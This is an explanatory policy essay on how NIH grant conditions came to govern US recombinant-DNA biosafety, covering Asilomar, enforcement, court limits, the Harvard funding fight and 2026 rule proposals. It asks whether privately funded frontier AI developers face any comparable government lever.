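# Public Research Funding as a Biosafety Lever, and Whether Privately Financed Frontier AI Has an Equivalent

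## How public money came to carry safety rules in biology, and why AI raises the question again

The US federal government controls much hazardous biological research by funding it. A university that accepts a research grant also accepts the attached safety rules, and it can lose the money if it breaks them. This arrangement dates from 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued rules for experiments that join genes from different species. Developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence, however, get their money mainly from private investors and large cloud companies. Whether the government has comparable leverage over them is disputed.

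A research grant is money that an agency awards for a stated project, usually after outside scientists have judged the proposal. The scientist's university or institute normally receives the money and accepts its terms, which can cover accounting, the care of laboratory animals, the protection of human volunteers, and safety. A funding condition is a rule that a recipient accepts in order to receive public money, and the agency can enforce it by withdrawing the money and imposing related penalties. The practice is old and extends well beyond biosafety. *Republic of Science Grants*, a draft law article by Bloomfield, argues that federal grantmakers have long used their authority to govern researchers and research institutions.

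### Recombinant DNA and synthetic biology

The 1976 rules concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources in a test tube. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the method. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A researcher extracts a plasmid and cuts it open with an enzyme, treats DNA from a second organism the same way, and mixes the two. Some of the plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which pass a copy of the added gene to both daughter cells each time they divide. The foreign material is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the cell's DNA, so a bacterium with a frog gene is still a bacterium. Bacteria altered this way can make human insulin or growth hormone.

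Biologists worried that recombinant DNA techniques might also create dangerous organisms. Their usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. A strain that acquired a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a cancer-causing virus, might escape the laboratory in an infected worker. In a draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH acknowledged that it knew of no case in which the technique had created a hazardous organism. It expected most bacteria with foreign genes to grow more slowly than their natural competitors and die out, but thought the data too limited to rule out an exception.

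Synthetic biology later let researchers design genetic sequences and build them from chemicals, instead of having to cut DNA out of living things. In 2002 a team published the construction of a poliovirus from its sequence. NIH extended its rules to synthetic genetic material in 2013, and they are now called the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules (NIH Guidelines). The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) still describes them as the backbone of US biosafety oversight.

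### From a voluntary pause to a condition of funding

Scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves. At a research conference in July 1973, participants voted to send an open letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and in July 1974 its members published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments voluntarily, asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

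The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center on the California coast. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with containment matched to the estimated danger of each type of experiment, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous types. The conference could not bind anyone. Its report urged individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies had written codes of practice.

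In the United States that job fell to the new NIH committee, which first met immediately after Asilomar and took most of the year to finish. A July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, most from people who found it too lax, and in December the committee compared three competing versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director only that year, then held a public hearing on the result, although no law required him to. He released the final Guidelines on June 23, 1976.

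The NIH rules were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar. The Asilomar wording allowed one experiment with part of a monkey virus under minimal containment, but the NIH rules required one of the two highest of four containment levels. The larger change was that the rules carried a sanction. NIH (1976) announced in a press statement that they applied from the day of release to research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. It planned to send copies to all of the roughly 25,000 organisations and people in that group.

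NIH attached the rules to grants largely through paperwork. Under the procedures it proposed in 1976, an application for recombinant DNA work had to include a signed agreement and a certificate from a safety committee at the applicant's institution. The reviewers who judged the science also judged whether the proposed containment was adequate, and a new NIH office had to clear the project before any money went out. Scientists had to ask before making significant changes to an approved experiment. The penalty for noncompliance was losing the grant or contract.

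### Why NIH used grants and Congress passed no statute

Fredrickson, the NIH director, noted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the director had long been able to issue guidelines for the investigators the agency supports, with no need for hearings or public comment. Formal regulations would have had more of the force of law, but would also have brought the procedures of a regulatory agency.

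Fredrickson also considered the Guidelines urgent enough to issue before completing the environmental review that federal law normally requires first. By his account, the Asilomar agreements were losing their influence over scientists, and critics in several university towns were threatening to get local rules or outright bans. NIH likewise reasoned that compliance with Asilomar, though high, would probably erode with time because nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it.

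In its environmental statement, NIH also weighed a statute against its own approach. A law could cover everyone uniformly and carry its own penalties. But Congress would take a long time to pass it, the government would have to set up and fund a new system to administer it, and the text would be hard to amend, although containment rules would "surely require timely revision". Most of the scientists who commented also opposed federal regulation. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes guidelines as rules that scientists follow partly out of professional obligation and partly for fear of losing NIH money.

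The promised flexibility came late. Fredrickson conceded that the Guidelines contained no procedure for revising them, and that they hardly changed for two and a half years while the science moved on. NIH began to amend them regularly, about every three months by Talbot's count, only after a revision took effect in January 1979.

NIH officials have also offered a principled reason for putting a funder in charge of safety. Shipp and Patterson (2003), in *The National Institutes of Health System for Enhancing the Science*, argued that an agency that hands out public money has a duty to see that recipients spend it safely. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, by contrast, thought in the 1970s that the agency paying for most recombinant DNA research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating it.

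By 1977, federal officials also saw a need for legislation. The 1976 Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies that funded such work soon adopted them, and although the rules were not law, each agency could enforce them on the researchers it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies were still not covered. A committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, searched existing statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous transport and public health, and found no law or combination of laws that would clearly reach all recombinant DNA work. In *Summary Statement*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 1977, Fredrickson (1977) reported the committee's view that new legislation was necessary, with registration of projects and licences for facilities.

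Congress did not make the NIH rules compulsory by statute. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, according to Talbot (Fredrickson's own history gives 12 for the whole two-year Congress), and committees heard more than 100 witnesses. The bills' supporters disagreed, for example, over whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, and scientists campaigned hard against the proposals. No bill reached the floor of either chamber. A few towns and two states made the NIH rules compulsory within their borders, while companies elsewhere could comply voluntarily. The funding condition therefore became the main national instrument partly by design and partly because the attempt to add a statute failed.

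### The same question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts itself to predict the data better, and then refining its behaviour. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Much of that compute is in the very large data centres of hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that rent out computing capacity. Google also builds its own frontier models.

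AI research once looked more like biology. Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than industry did, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). In 2023, industry produced 51, academia 15 and governments two. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also described expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, whose commitments to share information with the government were voluntary (CNAS, 2025).

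People who want rules for AI often point to the 1975 Asilomar meeting. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 and drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. In March 2023, an open letter citing those principles asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the 1975 meeting as proof that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls without giving up scientific progress.

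Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* recalled Berg's remark that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and contrasted them with AI scientists, most of whom work for private companies. Berg was explaining why his colleagues felt free to meet and speak their minds, but his observation matters as much for enforcement. Breaking the biologists' agreement carried a penalty within 16 months because NIH, which wrote the detailed rules, was also paying for much of the research. If AI developers reached a similar agreement, it is not obvious which public body could attach a penalty to it as NIH did.

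Biology now has a similar problem. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controls on data that could help AI models design dangerous pathogens. It criticizes the NIH Guidelines for covering only institutions that accept NIH grants, and calls for rules that apply to all scientists, whoever funds them.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that frontier AI has no equivalent of the biosafety lever rests on the following premises, each listed with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

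1. Institutions that needed public money did the risky biology. A substantial amount of hazardous work at companies or institutes that could do without federal grants would count against this.
2. Government could attach safety rules that bound those institutions. The premise would be in trouble if courts or statutes blocked such conditions, or if an institution could escape them by moving a dangerous project onto private money.
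3. The rules changed conduct. Signs that laboratories would have taken the same precautions anyway, or that they ignored the rules and kept their grants, would weaken it.
4. Frontier AI developers do not need public money. One counterexample would be a public contract, computing facility or other resource whose loss would hurt a developer more than the safety condition attached to it.
5. Nothing else gives government a comparable hold. A purchasing rule, a licensing law or pressure through investors and cloud providers would refute this if it could bind developers about as firmly as grants bound universities.

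The conclusion is that frontier AI offers no equivalent lever.

A university can survive the loss of one grant, and an AI company may welcome a government contract that it could easily replace. Whether a safety condition works therefore depends on how much the recipient would lose without the public resource, compared with how burdensome the condition is. A recipient that is only mildly dependent may accept a rule that is easy to follow, but even heavy dependence may not secure compliance with a burdensome one.

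"Equivalent" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same mechanism, in which developers accept safety rules as a condition of public support, or any power that gets the same result. A licensing law for AI would be an equivalent only in the second sense. If the biology rules turned out to have changed little in the laboratory, the conclusion about AI could still be true, but the lack of a funding lever would matter much less.

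## What a funding condition is and when it binds

A funding condition binds only recipients who accept it, whereas a regulation applies whether or not people agree to it. Federal rules on especially dangerous pathogens, for example, cover any laboratory that holds these pathogens, even one that has never had a grant.

A purchase contract also depends on consent, but the government is buying something for its own use. A 1977 statute requires federal agencies to use a contract when they mainly want goods or services, and a grant when they mainly want to support someone else's work for a public purpose. With a tax incentive, the recipient chooses the project. A company that meets the legal test for the federal research tax credit can claim it without an agency reviewing the experiment first. A voluntary pledge, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, offers no money and carries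 no formal penalty.

A federal agency generally needs authority from a statute to impose a substantive condition on a grant, as the White House Office of Management and Budget acknowledged in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a grant, with the statute that created the programme first, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the grant agreement.

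### From promise to penalty

Enforcement starts with two kinds of paperwork, assurances and certifications. An assurance is an institution's written promise to follow a set of rules for as long as it holds federal money. A certification is a statement that the institution has met a particular requirement, usually made when it applies for a grant or asks for payment. An institution that later breaks the rules may therefore also have made a false statement to the government.

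Any organisation that spends at least $1 million of federal award money in a year must also pay for an independent audit. Auditors check accounts and compliance records. They are unlikely to notice a scientist handling a virus at too low a containment level, so the government depends more on incident reports, inspections and whistleblowers to learn of safety breaches.

An agency that finds a breach can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend the grant or terminate it. Under the government-wide rules of 2013, an agency could terminate a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient had broken the terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Since 2020, agencies have also been able to terminate a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

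Debarment goes further, because it shuts a person or organisation out of new grants and contracts across the executive branch. Officials must give notice and let the accused party respond, but they need only show that serious misconduct more likely than not occurred. They can suspend a party from new awards while they investigate. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years, but in January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services debarred EcoHealth Alliance for five years. EcoHealth is a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

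An institution can owe more under the False Claims Act than its grant was worth. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to win and keep federal grants, and the former employee who sued received $33.75 million. The threat is weaker for public universities because the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that whistleblowers cannot use the Act to sue states, and courts often treat a state university as part of the state.

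Breaking a grant term does not automatically violate the Act. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a clinic that billed Medicaid for care by unlicensed staff, the Supreme Court called this a demanding test. The government cannot make a rule material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If officials regularly pay despite knowing that a rule has been broken, that is strong evidence that the rule is not material. An agency that keeps paying grantees despite known biosafety lapses therefore weakens its case against later violators.

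A May 2025 presidential order told agencies to make life-science grantees agree in advance that compliance with its biosafety terms is material. Under *Escobar*, such an agreement supports the government's case but does not decide it. The 2026 US policy on high-risk life-science research also has its own penalties.

### When an institution takes the money and when it obeys

A simple model divides the institution's decision into two steps. Let G be the yearly value of the public money to the institution and C the yearly cost of complying with the condition. An institution that intends to keep its word takes the money if

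G > C.

Once it has the money, it could save C by ignoring the rule. Let L be what it would lose if caught, and p the yearly chance of being caught and punished. It has a financial reason to obey if

p × L > C.

Harvard, for example, reported $686 million in federal research funding for the 2024 fiscal year, about 11% of its operating revenue. This is an upper limit on G, because the university has to spend the money on the research. For L, we can use the nearly $2.7 billion in research grants at issue in Harvard's lawsuit against the government. L is larger than G here because a university that loses its grants also loses future years of funding.

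Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs Harvard $20 million a year and that breaking the condition carries a 5% yearly chance of being caught and losing $2.7 billion. Harvard would take the money, since $686 million is far more than $20 million. It would also comply, since the expected loss from breaking the condition is 5% of $2.7 billion, or $135 million, which is more than compliance costs. Even a 0.75% chance of losing the $2.7 billion would be enough to make compliance worthwhile.

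The table shows what happens as federal funding shrinks while the assumed C and p stay the same.

| Federal funding compared with the starting case | G, per year | L | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $686 million | $2,700 million | $135 million | Takes the money and obeys |
| 10% | $69 million | $270 million | $13.5 million | Takes the money, but would save by disobeying |
| 2% | $14 million | $54 million | $2.7 million | Declines the money |

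On these assumptions, a university loses its incentive to obey the condition once yearly funding falls below about $100 million, but the money remains worth taking down to $20 million. Between those amounts, it has reason to sign the agreement and then skimp on compliance. At the bottom of the table, an honest university declines the money and is no longer bound by the rule, but a dishonest one would still accept because it never intended to pay C.

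The result is also sensitive to L. Funders rarely withdraw everything over one safety breach. If the only penalty were the loss of a single $2 million grant (another assumed figure), a university would save money by dropping its $20 million compliance programme even if it were certain to be caught. This is why penalties that reach beyond the offending project, such as debarment, matter. The model leaves out professional duty, reputation and the fear of infecting one's own staff, all of which can make scientists careful even when the financial penalty is too small to do so.

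### Constitutional limits on conditions for private recipients

The First Amendment's protection of speech is the main constitutional limit on funding conditions for universities, companies and nonprofits. Three Supreme Court decisions define that limit.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a restriction on federal family planning money. Clinics that took the money could not counsel patients about abortion, or refer them for one, within the funded project. The majority reasoned that the government may pay for one activity and not another, and that the clinics remained free to discuss abortion in separate programmes they paid for themselves. By the same logic, a funder can make a particular level of containment a condition of paying for virus research.

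In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a condition that reached much further into the institution. A university would lose several kinds of federal funding if any part of it denied military recruiters the same access as other employers. Law schools that objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people sued. The Court reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding, and that the rule governed conduct rather than speech. Laboratory containment is also conduct that Congress could regulate directly, so *FAIR* supports biosafety conditions that extend to work the government did not fund.

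In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court voted six to two to strike down a condition on federal money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. The condition required recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, which some feared would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Court held that the government may set the limits of the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside that programme.

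Two other well-known cases set limits that protect states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. It required conditions to serve the general welfare, be clear in advance, relate to the purpose of the spending and respect other constitutional limits. It also warned that financial pressure could become compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found compulsion because Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, over 10% of the average state's budget, if the state refused to expand the programme.

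The coercion rule exists because states are governments in their own right, and Congress may not command them to run federal programmes. Harvard is a private university, so it could not win under *NFIB* by showing that it had no realistic choice, even though federal research money made up a similar share of its revenue. Courts do require the government to give private recipients clear notice too.

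### Could a funder restrict publication of research it did not fund?

Suppose a university team uses a private foundation's money to identify mutations that help a virus spread between mammals. The university also has NIH grants. NIH might make those grants conditional on the team following federal containment rules, or on the university withholding the team's results until NIH approves them.

The containment condition is more likely to be upheld in court because it governs conduct, and under *FAIR* Congress can condition funding on conduct it could require directly. NIH would still need statutory authority and would have to announce the condition in advance.

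The publication condition would reach speech outside the funded programme, and the Court rejected that kind of condition in *Alliance for Open Society*. The argument from *FAIR* does not help much, because courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district judge held that a clause requiring NIH's approval to release preliminary findings from an artificial heart study violated the First Amendment, even though the government was paying for the work.

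The government could reply that instructions for making a pandemic virus are far more dangerous than early data on a heart device. A court might accept a short delay for review, or the removal of a few technical details, if officials could show a grave and specific danger. The Supreme Court has never decided such a case. Courts would probably strike down a general power to approve publication of unfunded work. A funder that wants control over dangerous results therefore has to act before the experiment, when it can still set rules for the laboratory.

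### Harvard and the use of grants for unrelated ends

Critics of funding conditions object that a government can use the same leverage for purposes unrelated to the research. The dispute over Harvard's grants is the leading recent example. In April 2025 the university rejected the Trump administration's demands for changes to its governance and policies. The administration froze Harvard's research funding and sent grant termination letters in May, citing the university's handling of antisemitism on campus.

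Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal district court in Boston ruled in September 2025 that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal, and ordered the government to restore the money. She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, as Casey and Thanawala (2026) reported in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*.

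The government appealed to the First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, which heard the case on October 5, 2026. By then the government had largely dropped antisemitism as an argument, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money". He described the case as a contract dispute that only the Court of Federal Claims could hear, and said the grant terms let the government stop paying "for any policy reason", even over lead paint or asbestos. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, which only a district court could order.

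The choice of court matters because the claims court mainly awards money after the fact and generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant. A university might eventually win there and still lose the laboratory staff it could not pay in the meantime.

The three judges seemed unconvinced by the government's arguments. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported that they appeared to think the right court had decided the case. According to The Harvard Crimson, Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that the administration had neither investigated nor made findings. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination on grounds including race and national origin in federally funded programmes, requires a hearing and an express finding before an agency cuts off funds. The appeal was still pending as of early December 2026.

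In August 2026 another judge dismissed a separate civil rights suit against Harvard because the government lacked evidence of current violations, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Antisemitism Case Against Harvard*. The government has appealed that ruling too.

Burroughs's decision leaves ordinary safety conditions intact. An agency that stops a grant because a laboratory broke its containment rules is enforcing a term that the recipient accepted and that concerns the funded work. But the case shows how quickly an administration can cut off funding and how long a recipient may have to fight to get it back.

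### The proposed 2026 grants rule

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 agencies proposed a rule that would make discretionary termination a standard term of most federal grants. An agency could end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest, including when the grant no longer served its priorities or "the national interest". It could also suspend work on similar grounds. Before an agency made an award, senior political appointees would review the proposal and have to check that it fitted the administration's priorities.

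OMB defends the termination clause as responsible management of public money. Government contracts have long let agencies stop buying things they no longer need, and OMB sees no reason why grants should be harder to end. It considered stricter screening and closer monitoring, but concluded that agencies would still need to be able to end awards early. Recipients would know the terms in advance, get a brief explanation and recover allowable costs up to the termination date. OMB also considered the *Dole* tests, although it doubted that they applied, and argued that the clause was not coercive because an applicant could turn the grant down. Its examples of past waste include laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, as well as diversity programmes and social media censorship tools.

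The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2026), a trade group, answered that agencies already had ample power to suspend or end grants when recipients broke the rules. It warned that a new administration could cancel grants in bulk for reasons unrelated to science, with little explanation and no right of appeal. Developing a drug can take 10 to 15 years, and a laboratory that loses its trained staff or a trial that loses its patients may not recover. Sweet (2026) reported in *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines* that Harvard also opposed the rule, arguing that it would politicize funding.

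Senate Democrats also argued that the rule exceeded OMB's legal authority and undermined Congress's control of spending, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law about providing financial leadership "to the executive branch". The Congressional Research Service noted that this law does not expressly let OMB bind anyone outside the executive branch, and that no federal court appears to have decided whether it does. A Massachusetts federal judge ruled in July 2026 that a policy change could not retroactively alter existing grants' terms to justify cancelling them, Law360 reported in *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. That reasoning would not protect recipients who accepted the new clause at the start.

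The proposal generally covers only conduct that federal money supports. A separate proposal from the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, would also restrict what recipients do outside funded programmes, according to EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Any restrictions it placed on speech would be more open to challenge under *Alliance for Open Society*.

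Easier termination could let an agency stop a dangerous project without first proving a violation, but it could also weaken the incentive to comply. A recipient that may lose its grant however well it behaves has less reason to spend money on compliance. In the model, if q is the chance that the government ends the funding for unrelated reasons, the expected loss from breaking the rule falls from p × L to (1 − q) × p × L. For an institution with $500 million at stake and the same assumed figures as before, the expected penalty is $25 million if q is zero, enough to justify spending $20 million on compliance. If q is 30%, the expected penalty drops to $17.5 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

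A spending law signed on September 2, 2026 bars OMB from finalizing the rule, or anything substantially similar, through December 11. In an appeal to its members, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, the American Institute of Biological Sciences said the National Science Foundation had dropped the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its own draft grant policy. The institute warned that other agencies were still writing parts of the rule into their policies.

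## How one NIH grant binds a whole institution

A university that accepts NIH money for a single recombinant DNA project must apply the NIH Guidelines to all of its recombinant DNA research, including projects that a charity or a company pays for. A scientist there therefore cannot escape the rules just by finding another funder. The Guidelines leave most decisions to the university's own institutional biosafety committee (IBC).

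### Risk groups, containment and approval

The Guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain them. They do not cover unmodified natural viruses, however dangerous.

The current edition, NIH (2024), sorts microbes into four risk groups by the harm they can do to a healthy adult. Group 1 microbes, such as common laboratory strains of *E. coli*, do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents, such as dengue virus, cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Group 3 agents, such as yellow fever virus, cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment may be available. Group 4 agents, such as Ebola virus, also cause serious or lethal disease, and prevention or treatment is usually not available.

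The four biosafety levels, BL1 to BL4, combine working practices, safety equipment and building features. People can work at an open bench at BL1, while a BL4 laboratory separates them from the microbe with sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits. Researchers can add biological containment, for example by using a host strain that survives poorly outside the laboratory.

The risk group is only a starting point for choosing the biosafety level. Scientists may grow dengue virus at BL2, for instance, but the Guidelines recommend stricter containment for injecting it into animals or studying how it spreads. Work with HIV moves up to BL3 at industrial volumes.

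The Guidelines divide experiments into six categories, which differ in who must approve the work and when it can start.

| Type of experiment | Who must approve | When work can start |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | The NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the IBC | After both approve |
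| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC | After both approve |
| Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers | The IBC and any other responsible regulator | After all approve |
| Modifying disease-causing microbes, growing more than 10 litres of culture, or using gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows) | The IBC | After the IBC approves |
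| Lower-risk work, such as combining genes from harmless bacteria | The IBC | As soon as the scientist registers it |
| Exempt work, including many routine experiments with laboratory *E. coli* | Nobody | At once |

The principal investigator, who leads the project, makes the first risk assessment, trains and supervises the staff, and reports accidents. A biosafety officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and gives technical advice. An institution must appoint one only if it works at BL3 or BL4, grows large volumes of organisms or uses gene drives.

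The IBC must have at least five members, at least two of whom represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. It independently assesses the containment a project needs, checks the facilities and staff training, and periodically reviews projects it has approved. Members may not help review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer questions. NIH approves the committee's membership but never sees most of the experiments the committee reviews.

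### One experiment from proposal to accident

Suppose a university virologist wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to dengue virus. Infected cells would then light up, making it easier to test drugs in cell cultures and later in mice.

She starts from the virus's risk group and proposes BL2 for the cell cultures. Because she is modifying a group 2 virus, she needs the IBC's approval before the work begins. She signs a registration document that gives the source of the added gene, the nature of its sequence, the virus and any carrier molecule she will use, the protein she expects the gene to produce, and the containment she proposes.

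The committee can discuss the proposal by email but cannot vote that way. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, it must meet in person or by phone or video, so that it can keep minutes and let the public attend where possible. Members consider the virus, the added gene and the planned procedures, and verify that the team has the right training. In this case they might accept BL2 for the cell cultures and ask for stricter precautions with the mice, since a bite or a needle could infect a worker. The minutes must record the containment level and the committee's reasoning. For meetings since June 1, 2025, the university must post the minutes on a public website, though it can redact trade secrets, private details and security information.

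The virologist may not put the gene into the virus until the IBC approves, because the Guidelines treat that step as the start of the research. If she later wants to use a different virus, she has to go back to the committee. The committee can require more containment than the Guidelines specify, but it generally needs NIH's permission to accept less.

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires the university to tell both NIH and the IBC immediately about a definite exposure at BL2, such as a technician pricking a finger with a contaminated needle. At BL3 and BL4, the university must also report possible exposures immediately. It has 30 days to report other significant accidents and violations.

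If the team had been working with natural dengue virus, the Guidelines would not have applied, even though the same needle could have caused the same disease. Many universities have their IBCs review unmodified pathogens anyway. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* describes this as entirely the institution's choice.

### What the condition covers

The NIH Guidelines cover US research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution if NIH supports any of the institution's work of this kind (NIH 2024, applicability section). The institution must ensure that all such research follows the Guidelines, "irrespective of the source of funding". NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the policy statement that sets the terms of its grants, also extends this duty to projects NIH does not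 fund.

When a foundation-funded project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its own funding for recombinant research anywhere at the institution, or require its approval before any recombinant project there goes ahead. It cannot take away the foundation's money. Suppose the foundation pays $1 million a year for the project and NIH pays $40 million a year for other recombinant work at the same university. The university could then lose $40 million a year over a project that NIH does not fund. In the earlier model, this institution-wide reach raises L, the loss from getting caught, far above the value of the offending project.

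The foundation-funded project at an NIH-funded university is therefore the clearest case. In a brochure, NIH tells researchers that they must follow the Guidelines even if it does not fund their own projects. But if the university's only NIH grant pays for a survey of sleeping habits, the university has no NIH support for recombinant research, and the Guidelines do not bind its other work.

A company that rents laboratory space on campus is harder to classify because the Guidelines have no specific rule for tenants. "Conducted at" could cover any research in the university's buildings, but the Guidelines define an institution as a public or private entity, which suggests that the tenant is an institution in its own right. The case for coverage is stronger if the company shares the university's staff and equipment than if it runs a separate laboratory. The university can remove the doubt by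 requiring compliance in the lease, and it has good reason to because its own grants are at risk. SIUE, a public university in Illinois, already charges small businesses to use its space and its research review committees.

A spin-off company in its own building next door is normally outside the condition, even if a professor founded it to develop a university discovery. If the company accepts an NIH grant for recombinant research, the Guidelines cover all of its recombinant work in the United States. They also cover work that the university sponsors at the company. If the university used NIH money to develop a gene therapy and then collaborates in the company's human trial of it, the trial must also comply. Supplying the material without collaborating does not trigger this requirement.

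If an institution has no NIH funding to lose, NIH can only encourage it to follow the Guidelines. Another funder or a state or local law may still require it to.

Switching a dangerous project to private money therefore doesn't exempt it from the condition, but moving it to a separate institution can. Outside the United States, the Guidelines generally apply only to projects that NIH supports and to some human trials of NIH-funded products.

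### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines on August 19, 2026. The draft, in *Request for Comment* (2026), covers all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards. It defines this as research that could threaten human health and involves a listed material, such as natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can cause fatal brain disease). Natural dengue virus would be covered for the first time.

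The trigger would also change. An institution would have to comply if it received "any NIH funding", whatever that money paid for.

| Institution | Work covered by the current Guidelines | Work covered by the draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has an NIH grant for recombinant research | All its recombinant research | All its laboratory biomedical research with biohazards |
| Has only an NIH grant for something else, such as a sleep survey | None | All its laboratory biomedical research with biohazards |
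| Has no NIH funding | None | None |

The penalties could also be wider. The draft does not limit them to grants for recombinant research, and a violation could count against the institution in future funding decisions. The draft's scope section does not distinguish between US and foreign institutions, so NIH would need to clarify whether a grant to a foreign university would bind that university's other work.

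Extending the trigger brings in institutions that depend less on NIH. Suppose a small college has a $300,000 annual NIH grant, and bringing all its biohazard work up to the new standard would cost $400,000 a year. The college would save money by giving up the grant, and NIH's conditions would then no longer apply to any of its laboratories. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records a meeting with the professional association of campus safety managers, held before the draft appeared. Some participants expected smaller institutions to struggle more with a wider scope because they have fewer resources.

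Institutions now register their IBC with NIH and update the membership every year. Under the draft, a senior official would instead sign an assurance, which NIH would have to approve. No covered research could go ahead without that approval, which would last up to four years and which NIH could restrict or withdraw. For an institution that wants to keep its NIH money, the assurance would work much like a licence for all its biohazard research, including privately funded work.

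The draft would also make accidents much easier for outsiders to see. People can already request incident reports under freedom of information law, but institutions would have to post them online for at least five years. This would include reports of minor incidents that only the IBC has to review, as well as serious ones that go to NIH. Institutions would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days.

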